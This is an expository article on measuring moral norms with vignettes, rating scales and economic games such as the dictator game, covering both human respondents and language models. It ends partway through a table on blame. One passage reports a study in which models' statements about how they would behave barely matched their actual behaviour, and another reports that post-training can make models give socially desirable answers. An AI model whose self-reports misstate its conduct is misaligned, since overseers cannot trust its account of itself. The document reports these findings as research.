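# Measuring moral norms with vignettes and rating scales, in people and in language models

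## What do a vignette and a rating scale measure?

Moral norms are the standards people use to judge whether conduct is acceptable. Some forbid harming others, and some require people to do their share of common work. Nobody can observe a norm directly, so psychologists and economists usually measure norms by asking people to judge a short written case, called a vignette. The method is decades old, and researchers now also apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn which norms the models' answers express.

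*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) used a vignette about a sculpture class in which Jenny and her partner have to weld pieces of metal together. Jenny wants only to join the metal and thinks her partner won't be hurt. She welds a piece that her partner is holding, and the heat burns her partner's hand.

A researcher could now ask how bad this was, whether the welding was forbidden, whether Jenny acted wrongly, or how much blame she deserves. The burn is bad no matter who caused it. Whether the welding was forbidden depends on the rules of the workshop. Jenny thought the welding was safe, so many people would say she did nothing wrong. Some of them would still blame her a little, because they think anyone who welds should know that metal carries heat. A person can give all of these answers about the same facts without contradicting themselves.

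The instrument consists of a vignette, a probe and a scale. The vignette gives the facts of the case. Cushman varied whether the agent believed that harm would follow, whether the agent wanted it, and whether it happened. This gave eight versions of each of eight settings (including a carnival and a dentist's office), or 64 vignettes. The probe is the question that follows, such as how wrong the agent's behaviour was or how much blame the agent deserves. The scale is the set of possible answers. For wrongness it ran from 1 ("Not at all") through 4 ("Somewhat") to 7 ("Very much"), and for permissibility from 1 ("Permissible") to 7 ("Forbidden"). Cushman could also have asked for a yes or no, reversed the options or labelled them differently. These choices and the choice of moral term in the probe make up the response form.

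Each of Cushman's respondents answered only one kind of probe, so they couldn't compare wrongness with blame and adjust their ratings to fit the contrast. Even so, whether harm occurred accounted for only 3% of the variation in wrongness ratings but 22% in blame ratings. The agent's belief that harm would follow accounted for 62% and 50%, respectively. In a second experiment, the outcome accounted for 3% of the variation in permissibility ratings and 20% in ratings of deserved punishment. Using the same vignettes, a researcher could therefore conclude that people hardly care about outcomes or that they care a good deal, depending on whether the researcher asked only about wrongness or only about blame.

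### Four kinds of moral judgment

Researchers use a wide range of questions to study "moral judgment". Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, lists studies in which participants were asked whether an act was bad, wrong, acceptable, permissible, appropriate, obligatory or blameworthy, and others in which they were asked how immoral the agent was. Malle sorts the judgments into four classes, which differ in what people judge and in the information they use.

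| Class | Typical terms | What people judge | What they mainly consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | bad, negative | Anything, including accidents | The behaviour and its outcome |
| Norm judgment | permissible, forbidden, obligatory | An intentional action, usually before anyone performs it | The action |
| Wrongness judgment | morally wrong, immoral | An intentional action that someone has performed | The action and the agent's mental states |
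| Blame judgment | blame, reproach | A person, for an intentional action or for unintentional behaviour and its outcome | The outcome, its cause, and the agent's intentions, reasons and ability to prevent it |

Breaking your own leg or telling an unfunny joke is bad but not morally wrong. A wrongness judgment is a judgment that an intentional act broke a moral norm, and it depends partly on the agent's reasons. In Malle's example, a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, unless he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. A blame judgment is a judgment of how much an agent is at fault, given what the agent caused, intended, knew and could have prevented. People can therefore blame someone for an accident. Psychologists disagree about the steps people go through to reach a blame judgment.

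Results from one class of judgment don't always carry over to another. Malle and colleagues compared permissibility and wrongness judgments using the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. Of the respondents asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said it was. Of those who were instead told that the protagonist had decided to switch, 49% called the decision morally wrong, more than the 35% expected if everyone who didn't consider switching permissible considered it wrong. People also gave different reasons, defending their permissibility judgments mostly by pointing to consequences and their wrongness judgments more often by pointing to norms and mental states. Some of the gap may come from timing, since one group judged an option and the other a completed decision, but the two classes normally differ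 in this way.

Other studies found less difference between moral terms. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, gave 660 respondents three dilemmas about sacrificing people and varied the term in the probe. By Malle's account, the average ratings for "wrong", "blame", "impermissible", "unacceptable" and "should" did not differ. The paper does report a subtler difference, in that the legal status of the act mattered more to people who rated impermissibility. Malle suspects that the shared rating scale and backward-looking wording led respondents to treat the probes as one question, but concedes that only a direct comparison could settle this.

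The choice of cases probably matters as well. In a sacrificial dilemma the agent acts on purpose and someone dies, so judgments of wrongness and blame are unlikely to differ much. They can differ more in Cushman's accidents and failed attempts, where the intention and the outcome don't match. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, reviewed the later evidence and concluded, much like Cushman, that wrongness judgments rest mainly on the agent's mental states, while blame and punishment also depend on outcomes. They add that outcomes matter partly because people who read about a bad result tend to infer that the agent was negligent.

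Even a well-chosen term does not guarantee that respondents make the judgment the researcher intends. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, object to the probe "Is it appropriate?", which many studies of moral dilemmas have used, because someone who answers yes may think the act is either permissible or required. Malle describes a study in which psychopaths and a control group rated events from "permissible" to "forbidden". The two groups differed on the quarter of the events that included accidents. It is unclear what it would mean to permit an accident, so the control group may have answered a question about blame instead.

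The scale can also fit badly, because seven steps between permissible and forbidden are finer than the distinctions people ordinarily draw with those words. In a large corpus of American English, people used "bad" 216 times more often in phrases of degree ("how bad", "pretty bad") than as a plain category. For "permissible" and other norm terms, Malle puts the same ratio between 0.2 and 1.5.

### Personal judgments and social norms

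All of these probes ask what the respondent personally thinks is right or wrong. Finding out what respondents believe about other people takes different questions. *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* (2024) separates the two kinds of belief with statements about a considerate habit, playing the piano via headphones. "The others mostly play the piano via headphones" concerns what others do, and "The others believe that they should play the piano via headphones" concerns what others approve of. A third statement, which begins "I am deeply convinced", covers the respondent's own view.

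The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a definition that settles which of these to call a social norm. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), holds that a social norm exists when enough people believe that a rule applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it on condition that others do so too. Bicchieri (2016) turns this into three things to measure:

- empirical expectations, or the belief that enough other people follow the rule;
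- normative expectations, or the belief that enough other people think one should follow it, or will punish those who do not;
- conditional preference, or the willingness to follow the rule because of these two beliefs.

A social norm in Bicchieri's sense requires all three. *Modelling social norms* (2024) notes that other researchers call the first "descriptive norms" and the second "injunctive norms". A belief about what others do is enough only for a fashion, and a conviction that someone would keep whatever others did is a personal moral rule rather than a social norm. A rating of Jenny's behaviour therefore measures personal judgments, even when averaged over thousands of respondents. To measure the social norm, a researcher would have to ask respondents what most people in their group do and what those people would think of Jenny.

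Bicchieri describes a country where bribery is widespread and tolerated, even though the law forbids it and many individuals condemn corruption. Knowing that someone there condemns corruption would not let us predict well whether that person will bribe an official.

People can also misjudge what others think. In a survey of 4,609 people in the labour force, *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* (2022) compared respondents' own attitudes with their estimates of the majority's. On whether employees should disclose where they go on vacation, their own answers averaged 2.74 on a four-point scale and their estimates of the majority's view averaged 2.19, which are on opposite sides of the 2.5 midpoint. Researchers call this kind of shared misperception pluralistic ignorance.

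Buchter, Mønsted and Lehmann (2020), in *Self-interested behaviour as a social norm*, tested whether people's conduct follows their expectations. Their 200 participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate. Before each round, participants said which move they expected from the other player and which move they thought the other player expected from them. In the first round, 88.2% of those who expected cooperation on both counts cooperated, compared with 11.2% of those who expected defection. This pattern fits a social norm, but the figures are correlations, and people who already meant to cooperate may have assumed that others were like them. Some economists also pay respondents to predict other people's answers, as in the two-step method that *Measuring Norms* (2024) examines.

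*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) explains norms without building them out of expectations and preferences. It proposes that people mostly act by completing culturally familiar patterns, much as a language model continues a text, and that sanctions as slight as a frown keep the patterns in place. On this account, too, a norm is a property of a group and its reactions, so one person's rating of a vignette is at best indirect evidence of it.

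### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. A blame scale has high test-retest reliability if a respondent who gives Jenny a 3 today gives her a 3 again next month. It has high parallel-forms reliability if "How much blame does Jenny deserve?" and "How blameworthy is Jenny?" produce the same ratings.

Construct validity is how far a score reflects the thing it is meant to measure and not something else. A blame score should reflect how far respondents think Jenny is at fault, and should not simply record how sorry they feel for her partner. Evidence for this comes in two main forms:

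- Convergent evidence is agreement with measures of related things. People who give Jenny more blame should also think that she owes a fuller apology.
- Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement where the theory predicts none. If Jenny could not have foreseen the burn, blame ratings should drop while ratings of how bad the burn was stay put.

In Cushman's experiments, outcomes affected punishment ratings almost as much as blame ratings. "Blame" can mean plain causation, as when people blame a cancelled picnic on the rain, and this could have explained the effect on the blame ratings. "Punish" has no such meaning, so the similar effect on punishment ratings is convergent evidence that the blame ratings measured a moral judgment.

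Reliability limits what any test of validity can show. As Lin (2025) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs*, random error in a measure puts a ceiling on how strongly its scores can correlate with anything else, and that ceiling is the square root of its reliability. If a blame scale has a reliability of 0.40, its ratings can correlate with a perfectly measured criterion at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63, however strong the true relationship is. High reliability by itself proves little about validity, since a respondent who answers 4 to everything is perfectly consistent. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) adds ecological validity to the usual criteria. For a model, this means that its test scores match its behaviour in realistic tasks such as giving advice.

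Lin also stresses that validity is a property of an interpretation of scores, not of a questionnaire. Evidence that a scale measures blame in adults therefore does not show that it measures blame in a language model, where the same score could mean something different.

### What "a model's norms" could mean

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose that after reading about Jenny a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "2", 0.3 to "3" and 0.2 to "1". Over many identical requests it will answer 2 about half the time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. This makes the answers repeatable, but as Lin points out, it may make them less typical of the model in ordinary use.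 Whatever the temperature, a thousand answers from one model can't be treated as answers from a thousand respondents. Researchers also need a readout, a rule for turning replies into scores, because a model may reply with a sentence or a refusal when they wanted a number.

A model first learns these probabilities from a huge body of text, and developers then adjust them in post-training. One common method is to have people compare or rate the model's answers, then train the model to make the preferred answers more probable. This particularly affects replies to moral questions. According to Lin, it can teach a model to agree with statements and give socially desirable answers, so a model may call fraud very wrong because raters rewarded such replies. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, measurements of the old one may no longer hold.

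"A model's norms" can mean what the model reports that people do or think, what it endorses itself, or what guides its conduct. These can differ, so a researcher who measures only one can miss the others. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), six models answered 1,296 prompts in which someone witnesses a crime, with the closeness between witness and culprit varied. The questions were whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" On rightness, every model's median rate of yes answers was above 0.9. The models predicted much less often that people would report the crime, and the rate fell as the relationship became closer. When a best friend burgled a house, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people would not do it.

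The models' answers about what they would do stayed close to their answers about what is right. The models were only stating intentions, with no actual crime to report, so this agreement doesn't show that they would act on their principles. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express when asked, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to models by comparing the principles they state in answer to general questions with their decisions in concrete scenarios.

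What models say they would do can differ widely from what they actually do. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a description of a situation and stated how they would behave in it. Their statements correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.04, which is close to no relationship. A company that wants to know whether a model will report fraud it finds in the accounts would therefore learn little from asking the model.

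## How are norms of cooperation measured?

Many shared goods, such as flatmates' clean kitchen or colleagues' credit for a joint report, depend on individual effort. Group members may be tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from a shared good without contributing to it. Norms of cooperation are the norms that condemn free riding.

Responses to a vignette about a lazy flatmate would be hard to interpret, because respondents who condemn the flatmate may be imagining details that the vignette leaves open, such as how dirty the kitchen is or whether the other flatmates have complained before. Economists avoid some of this by describing a game played for money. The rules specify how much each choice costs the player and how much it gives everyone else, so respondents have less to fill in. However, the game is artificial, and judgments of it may not carry over to everyday situations such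 as sharing a kitchen.

### The public goods game

The usual model of a shared good is the public goods game. Each of n players receives e tokens and decides how many of them to contribute to a common project. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, write a player's income as

income = e − own contribution + α × (sum of all contributions)

Here α is the amount every player gets back for each token in the project, and it lies between 1/n and 1. A player always earns more by contributing less, because α is below 1, but the group earns more with every token contributed, because α is above 1/n.

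*Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas* (Cubitt, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which two players each have 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared project. A player gets £1 for each token they keep. Each contributed token adds £1.50 to the project, which the players split equally, so each gets £0.75 per token (α = 0.75). If A contributes all 20 tokens and B contributes none, the project is worth £30 and pays each player £15. A ends with £15, while B also has £20 from the tokens they kept and ends with £35.

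| A contributes | B contributes | A's income | B's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £20 | £20 |
| 20 | 0 | £15 | £35 |
| 20 | 20 | £30 | £30 |

When A contributes everything, B gains £5 by free riding instead of doing the same, and A loses £15.

### Personal judgments of a free rider

Cubitt and colleagues asked 538 students at the University of Nottingham to judge Person B, who free rides completely in every version of the vignette. After each version, the students answered the question "How do you rate Person B's morality?" on a scale from −50 (extremely bad) to +50 (extremely good). The students only read about the game and did not play it. Earlier experiments had shown that players get angry at free riders and will pay to punish them, but a player who has just lost money may be angry without thinking that the free rider did anything immoral.

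The researchers did not let respondents fine B, even hypothetically, because respondents might have used the fine to even out the incomes. They also did not pay for particular answers, because a personal judgment has no correct answer. They offered half of the people they invited entry into a prize draw for taking part. More people responded in that half (306, against 232 in the other), but the ratings did not differ reliably between the two.

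The vignettes varied in three ways:

- **Wording.** In the "give" version, each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. In the "take" version, the project starts with 40 tokens and each player decides how many to withdraw, up to 20. Withdrawing 20 tokens has exactly the same effect on both incomes as contributing none.
- **Order of moves.** Either the players choose simultaneously, without knowing what the other has done, or B sees A's choice first.
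- **A's contribution.** A puts in, or leaves in, 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens.

Each respondent saw only one combination of wording and order, but rated B at all five levels of A's contribution. Cubitt and colleagues use the term "moral evaluation function" for how a respondent's moral rating of B depends on A's contribution. The function is flat if the respondent judges B's free riding the same whatever A contributed, and falls if the respondent judges B more harshly the more A contributed. Respondents always saw A's contributions in rising order, which may have encouraged some of them to lower their ratings as they went.

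The table gives the average functions for women, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' regressions. Men's ratings were one or two points lower, a difference that may be due to chance.

| A's contribution | Simultaneous, give | Simultaneous, take | B sees A's choice, give | B sees A's choice, take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | −2.2 | +7.3 | +8.4 |
| 5 | −17.5 | −8.5 | −20.1 | −11.4 |
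| 10 | −19.4 | −11.2 | −27.9 | −18.1 |
| 15 | −20.8 | −13.1 | −33.3 | −24.1 |
| 20 | −23.5 | −14.8 | −38.3 | −29.0 |

Respondents condemned B more for failing to contribute than for withdrawing everything. The difference averaged about eight points when A and B moved simultaneously and about nine when B knew that A had contributed something. This difference is a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently.

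All four averages fall as A's contribution rises, but with simultaneous moves the average describes few people well. Flat functions were the most common there, at 46.7% of respondents for the give wording and 52.9% for the take wording, while falling functions made up 38.5% and 30.4%. The averages alone would therefore suggest that people generally judge B by what A contributed, when about half of them did not. Only 12.8% of respondents rated free riding zero throughout, treating it as morally insignificant. The framing effect came from respondents without falling functions, as those with them showed no reliable effect.

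When B could see A's choice, only about 5% of respondents had a flat function, while 88.3% (give) and 77.4% (take) had a falling one. Respondents even mildly approved of B for free riding on someone who had already done so, which Cubitt and colleagues call "ratting on a rat". They rated B negatively when both players free rode without knowing the other's choice, although both players end with £20 in either case. Respondents presumably saw B's choice as fair retaliation when B knew what A had done.

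### Why outcomes cannot explain the wording effect

Consequentialism is the view that an action's value depends entirely on its consequences, compared with those of the other available actions. In the simple form of this view, the consequences that matter here are the two players' incomes. Someone who judges B this way must give the same rating under both wordings, since B's alternatives and the incomes that result from B's free riding are the same in both. The average ratings differed, so many respondents can't have been judging this way.

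A consequentialist could reply that the incomes are not the only consequences, because under the take wording a withdrawal also occurs. Cubitt and colleagues answer that this makes consequentialism trivial, because if every feature of an action counts as a consequence, judging actions by their consequences is no different from judging them in any other way. Someone who thinks that withholding and withdrawing are different kinds of act can explain the effect more directly, but has to say why withholding is worse.

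The falling functions are easier to defend when B sees A's choice. A respondent who dislikes unequal incomes can hold that B ought to match whatever A gives, and B knowingly fails to do so. This defence doesn't work with simultaneous moves, because B neither controlled A's contribution nor knew about it. Cubitt and colleagues mention the doctrine of moral luck, on which people can deserve blame for results that depend partly on chance. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a driver who has neglected to check his brakes blames himself far more if he kills a child who runs into the road than if the road stays empty. By analogy, B is unlucky that A turned out to be generous. The respondents may instead have had no principle in mind and just felt angrier when A gave a lot and got little back. The experiment could not separate these explanations, though the researchers think the results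 as a whole fit an emotional account somewhat better.

The probe may also have contributed, because the students rated B's morality, which, like blame, is a judgment of a person. If they had rated the wrongness of B's choice instead, more of them might have given flat ratings, since outcomes had little effect on wrongness ratings in Cushman's experiments.

The direction of the framing effect surprised the researchers, who had expected respondents to judge taking more harshly because people tend to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and a withdrawal looks like a loss for A. They later suggested two explanations but tested neither: respondents may have seen the 20 tokens in the give version as a gift that B ought to share, or it may have been less clear in the take version who was responsible for the project.

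### Paying respondents to match each other

The Nottingham ratings are personal judgments, so they don't measure what the students thought other people would approve of. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) presents a method for measuring such beliefs, which has become a standard tool in economics.

Respondents read about a person who has to choose between several actions, and rate each action as "very socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially appropriate" or "very socially appropriate". At the end the researchers pick one action at random, and respondents earn a bonus if their rating of it matches the most common rating in their session. In the original study the bonus was $5 or $10, on top of $7 for taking part.

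The bonus turns the questionnaire into a coordination game, in which players do best by giving the same answer as everyone else but cannot talk to each other. People solve such games by looking for a focal point, an answer that stands out to all of them. Krupka and Weber propose that a shared norm provides one. A respondent who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money will still earn more by ticking "very socially inappropriate" if the others are likely to tick it. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because respondents might have all chosen the middle of the scale for no moral reason.

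The four ratings score −1, −1/3, +1/3 and +1, and an action's mean score is its appropriateness, written N. For one action, 3% of respondents chose the lowest rating, 30% the next, 61% the third and 7% the highest. This gives N = −0.03 − 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.14. Krupka and Weber treat the scores of all the actions as the norm, not only the action with the highest score. In their example, arriving five minutes late is less inappropriate for drinks with friends than for a funeral, even if being on time is always best.

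The researchers applied the method to the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. In the standard version, the "dictator" starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator can give any amount. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions. They had 107 people rate the standard version and 92 rate the bully version.

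| Dictator and recipient end with | Standard version | N | Bully version | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Give or take $0 | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

Respondents rated taking from the other player as less appropriate than not giving when both left that player with the same amount. The gap was small when the dictator ended up with everything and larger for intermediate divisions.

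This is the opposite of what Cubitt and colleagues found. A likely reason is ownership, since the bully takes money the recipient already has, while the free rider withdraws tokens from a project that belongs to neither player. The studies also differ in the game, the probe and the payment, so comparing them can't show whether ownership explains the opposite results. They do at least show that people don't consistently condemn taking either more or less harshly than not giving.

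### From ratings to choices

Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict what people do. They assumed that a dictator weighs money against appropriateness, so that the utility of an action is

u = β × (dictator's income) + γ × N

where β is the weight on money and γ the weight on the norm. They then had 106 other students, who had not rated anything, act as dictators with real money, and estimated the weights that best fitted these students' choices. The estimates were β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858.

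With these weights, keeping all $10 in the standard version has a utility of 6.56 − 1.49 = 5.07, and an equal split has 3.28 + 1.62 = 4.90. In the bully version, ending with $10 has a utility of 6.56 − 1.67 = 4.89, and an equal split has 3.28 + 1.73 = 5.01. The incomes are the same in both versions, but the equal split has the higher utility only in the bully version.

In the model, people are more likely to choose an action with a higher utility but not certain to, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities is e raised to the difference in their utilities. The model therefore predicts that keeping everything will be about 1.2 times as common as an equal split in the standard version and about 0.9 times as common in the bully version. In the standard version, 16 dictators kept everything and 8 split equally, a ratio of 2. In the bully version, the numbers were 16 and 18, a ratio of 0.9.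 The model correctly predicts the direction of the change but understates its size. The bully version's wording, which invited dictators to take, made them more generous. They left the recipient $3.11 on average, compared with $2.46 in the standard version.

The weights can also be used to express the norm's value in dollars. Taking a "very appropriate" action instead of a "very inappropriate" one raises N by 2, which is worth 2γ/β, or $5.66, to the average dictator.

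Krupka and Weber also collected ratings for games from other researchers' experiments. In one, dictators could leave with $10 without the recipient learning about the game. Respondents gave this exit a score of −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping $10 in the standard game, and a majority of dictators had used it. In another, with $5 to divide, the score for giving nothing rose from −0.75 to −0.26 when the dictator could also take $1 from the recipient. People apparently judge an action partly by what worse actions were possible.

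The amount people would give up to follow the norm was less stable. It was $5.68 in the experiment with the exit but $2.67 in the one with $5 to divide, and weights estimated from the $10 games predicted more fairness in the $5 game than people showed. The effect of the bully version on behaviour is also in doubt, because Capraro and colleagues list four studies in which dictators were not more generous when the game let them take money. The ratings have held up better than these findings about behaviour.

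### Do the ratings measure a norm?

Respondents earn the bonus whenever they give the same answer, whether or not that answer reflects a norm. They could instead be reporting what most people do as dictators in the dictator game, or choosing the answer that stands out.

Krupka and Weber reply that if people had reported what they expected dictators to do, they would have had to believe that nearly everyone splits the money equally. Only 8 of 52 dictators did so in the standard version. They also cite a follow-up study of tipping and punctuality, in which foreign-born students in the United States gave different ratings when trying to match Americans' answers than when trying to match those of people from their own country. Students who were looking only for an eye-catching answer would have had no reason to change their ratings.

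Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2022), in *The coordinating power of social norms*, tested the objection by adding visual labels that made particular answers stand out. The labels made little difference for actions with a clear norm, but the ratings were less robust where no clear norm existed. Krupka and Weber's own data include an action without a clear norm, the dictator giving away all $10, which 43% of respondents rated "very appropriate" and 26% "very inappropriate". Only 18% chose "somewhat appropriate", even though the mean of 0.18 suggests mild approval. Anyone who uses the method should therefore check the spread of the answers before treating the mean as a norm.

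Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) had dictators, recipients and uninvolved people rate the same actions, and found that the ratings did not depend on the rater's role. Role could have biased the ratings, since recipients would like dictators to be generous.

### Simpler questions and no payment

Respondents may also find the task confusing, because they are asked whether they believe an action is appropriate but earn the bonus by guessing what others will answer. In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They repeated the dictator-game study with 751 people in the United States and compared the method with simpler ones.

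One group, the evaluators, rated how socially appropriate each action was and received no bonus. A second group guessed the evaluators' most common rating, with or without a bonus for being right. A third group followed Krupka and Weber's method, again with or without a bonus. Each person saw either the standard or the bully version. The table shows how much lower the ratings were in the bully version, averaged over the five divisions that favour the dictator.

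| Method | Bonus | Gap between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' own ratings | No | 0.43 |
| Guess the evaluators' ratings | Yes | 0.36 |
| Guess the evaluators' ratings | No | 0.27 |
| Krupka and Weber's method | Yes | 0.22 |
| Krupka and Weber's method | No | 0.17 |

Every method replicated the original finding that people consider taking less appropriate. The bonus did not reliably affect the ratings. The evaluators' gap was about twice as large as the gap from Krupka and Weber's paid method, and this was the only reliable difference from that method.

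Almost half of the people who used Krupka and Weber's method failed a question about the task on their first attempt, compared with fewer than 10% of the evaluators. Huffman and colleagues think that the gap shrinks mainly because respondents have to guess what others are guessing. If they are unsure whether others will pay attention to the wording, it is safer to coordinate on the final amounts of money. The method would then tend to understate differences between norms, so researchers who find no difference with it should be careful about concluding that none exists.

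These results also help explain the conflicting findings on taking. If Cubitt and colleagues had found the reverse pattern because they asked for people's own views, the gap should have shrunk or reversed among the evaluators. It grew instead, so a difference between the games, such as who owns the money, is a better explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the evaluators were still rating what is *socially* appropriate.

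Huffman and colleagues also checked which ratings best predicted the choices of Krupka and Weber's original dictators. The evaluators' ratings did, but the margin was so small that this is weak evidence. Huffman and colleagues cite another comparison, by Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, in which Krupka and Weber's method best predicted behaviour in dictator games that did not include the bully version.

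Other tests also suggest that the answers are stable. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, varied how prominently the instructions mentioned payment for matching other people's answers, with more than 1,200 participants, and the pattern of answers stayed the same. In an earlier version of that study, people gave sensible ratings whether or not they had understood the task. This is reassuring about the ratings, but it is a problem for the theory that people choose them by looking for a focal point, because people who don't know they are playing a coordination game can't be looking for one. Some of them are probably saying what they think is appropriate, which in a dictator game is close to what everyone else thinks.

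Payment may matter more when people have a motive to distort their answers. *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (2026) examines the bonus in three studies with 5,114 participants. The bonus improved answers only modestly overall, but it reduced bias when respondents' own interests conflicted with answering accurately.

### Asking separately what people do and approve of

A rating of appropriateness covers only the normative expectation in Bicchieri's definition, not the empirical expectation or the conditional preference. In the dictator game, respondents agreed strongly that an equal split is the most appropriate choice, but most dictators chose a different split.

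Bicchieri's approach is to ask about each belief separately. For the dictator game, the questions could be:

- What do you think a dictator should give? (personal judgment)
- What do you think most other participants answered to that question? (normative expectation)
- How many dictators out of 100 do you think gave half? (empirical expectation)
- Would you still give half if you learned that most dictators gave nothing? (conditional preference)

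The middle two have correct answers, so researchers can pay for accuracy. To measure the normative expectation, they use a two-step procedure that Bicchieri developed with the economist Erte Xiao. Participants first state their own view without a bonus, then earn money for correctly guessing the most common view. Unlike in Krupka and Weber's method, the target is fixed before anyone guesses, so participants don't have to think about what others are guessing.

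The unpaid first step is the weak point. Participants who care about looking good may claim to favour an equal split when they don't, a risk that *Measuring Norms* examines. The second step can't correct this, because it pays people for predicting others' answers, whether or not those answers were sincere. If everybody gives the respectable answer and expects others to do the same, their guesses will be accurate but still misrepresent people's private views.

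Plaß (2025), in *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, varied the questions in a dictator game. Paying participants for their guesses about others' views brought those guesses significantly closer to the actual majority view. Asking participants to name an unfair share as well as a fair one did not change their own views or their guesses about others' views, but it led them to expect that more dictators had given a fair share. The wording of one question can thus affect the answer to another, and beliefs about behaviour seem to change more easily than beliefs about approval.

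In simple cases such as the dictator game, the choice of method has little effect on which actions are rated appropriate. It matters more when people privately disagree with what they think is the common view. Researchers then need to ask separately what respondents believe and what they think others believe, because a single appropriateness score can't show whether respondents share the norm or only think that others do.

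### Norms for a language model that divides money

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used Krupka and Weber's method to test whether people hold a language model to the same norms as a person. The respondents were people, so the study doesn't measure the norms that models express when they judge cooperators and defectors.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people from a representative British sample rated the eleven ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. The dictator was a person for half of them, while the other half read that this person had delegated the task to a language model. Respondents could earn £0.50 for matching the most common answer.

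Raters judged an equal split the most appropriate division in both groups, but they scored it about 0.78 when a person made it and 0.58 when a model did. The model's scores were reliably lower for eight of the eleven divisions, from giving nothing to giving £7. The largest difference was 0.21, for giving £4. The scores did not differ reliably for gifts of £8 or more.

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that the norm stayed the same, because the best-rated division did not change, but that people became less accepting of the model's choices. The norm did change under Krupka and Weber's definition, in which the norm is the full set of scores. Scores fell even for the equal split, which is unfair to nobody, so some respondents probably objected to delegating the decision to a model.

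The vignette did not make clear who would end up with the model's share of the money. Respondents read that the model "will receive £10", and the answer options listed what the model and the other participant would each get, without mentioning the person who had delegated the task. Some respondents may have pictured a program keeping money that it has no use for. This would explain why they disliked seeing it keep a large share, and why nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over all £10 when the dictator was a model. Telling respondents who would end up with the money would show how much of the difference remains.

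The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A representative sample of 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer. One group read about two people, another about a model making the offer to a person, and a third about a person making the offer to a model.

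Respondents thought it no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a model than one from a person, but they were more tolerant of rejecting generous offers from a model. Rejecting an offer of all $10 scored about −0.58 when the offer came from a person and −0.41 when it came from a model, so most still considered it inappropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model acting for someone to give away too much of that person's money. When a model rejected the offers, the ratings did not differ reliably from those for a person, which suggests that people accept a model turning down an unfair deal on someone's behalf.

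Actual players have behaved differently. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an earlier experiment in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, and high offers less often. The results may conflict because people in that experiment played repeatedly, while the vignettes described a single game. People may also react to an AI's offer in ways they would not call appropriate if asked.

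## How is blame measured?

In a public goods game, the free rider acts on purpose, and the rules set what the choice costs the other player. People also blame each other for accidents, and for harm they tried to cause but didn't. A vignette about blame therefore needs more detail: who caused the harm, whether they meant to, why they did it, and whether they could have prevented it.

### The path model of blame

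In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose that people normally settle these questions in a set order. They call their theory the path model.

1. A person notices an event that violates a norm, such as a burnt hand.
2. The person asks whether somebody caused it. If nobody did, the person may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame.
3. If somebody did, the person asks whether the agent acted intentionally.
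4. If the agent did, the agent's reasons determine the blame. Self-defence can reduce it to almost nothing, while a selfish or vengeful motive increases it.
5. If the agent did not, the person asks whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and was able to prevent it. Being able to prevent it includes being able to foresee it. The agent gets blame only if both answers are yes.

Researchers can vary the answer at each step by changing details of the vignette. The table shows these changes for a vignette in which Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding.

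| Factor | Should increase blame | Should reduce blame |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Jenny's welding heats the metal | Another student's torch heats it |
| Intention | Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand | Jenny only wants to join the metal |
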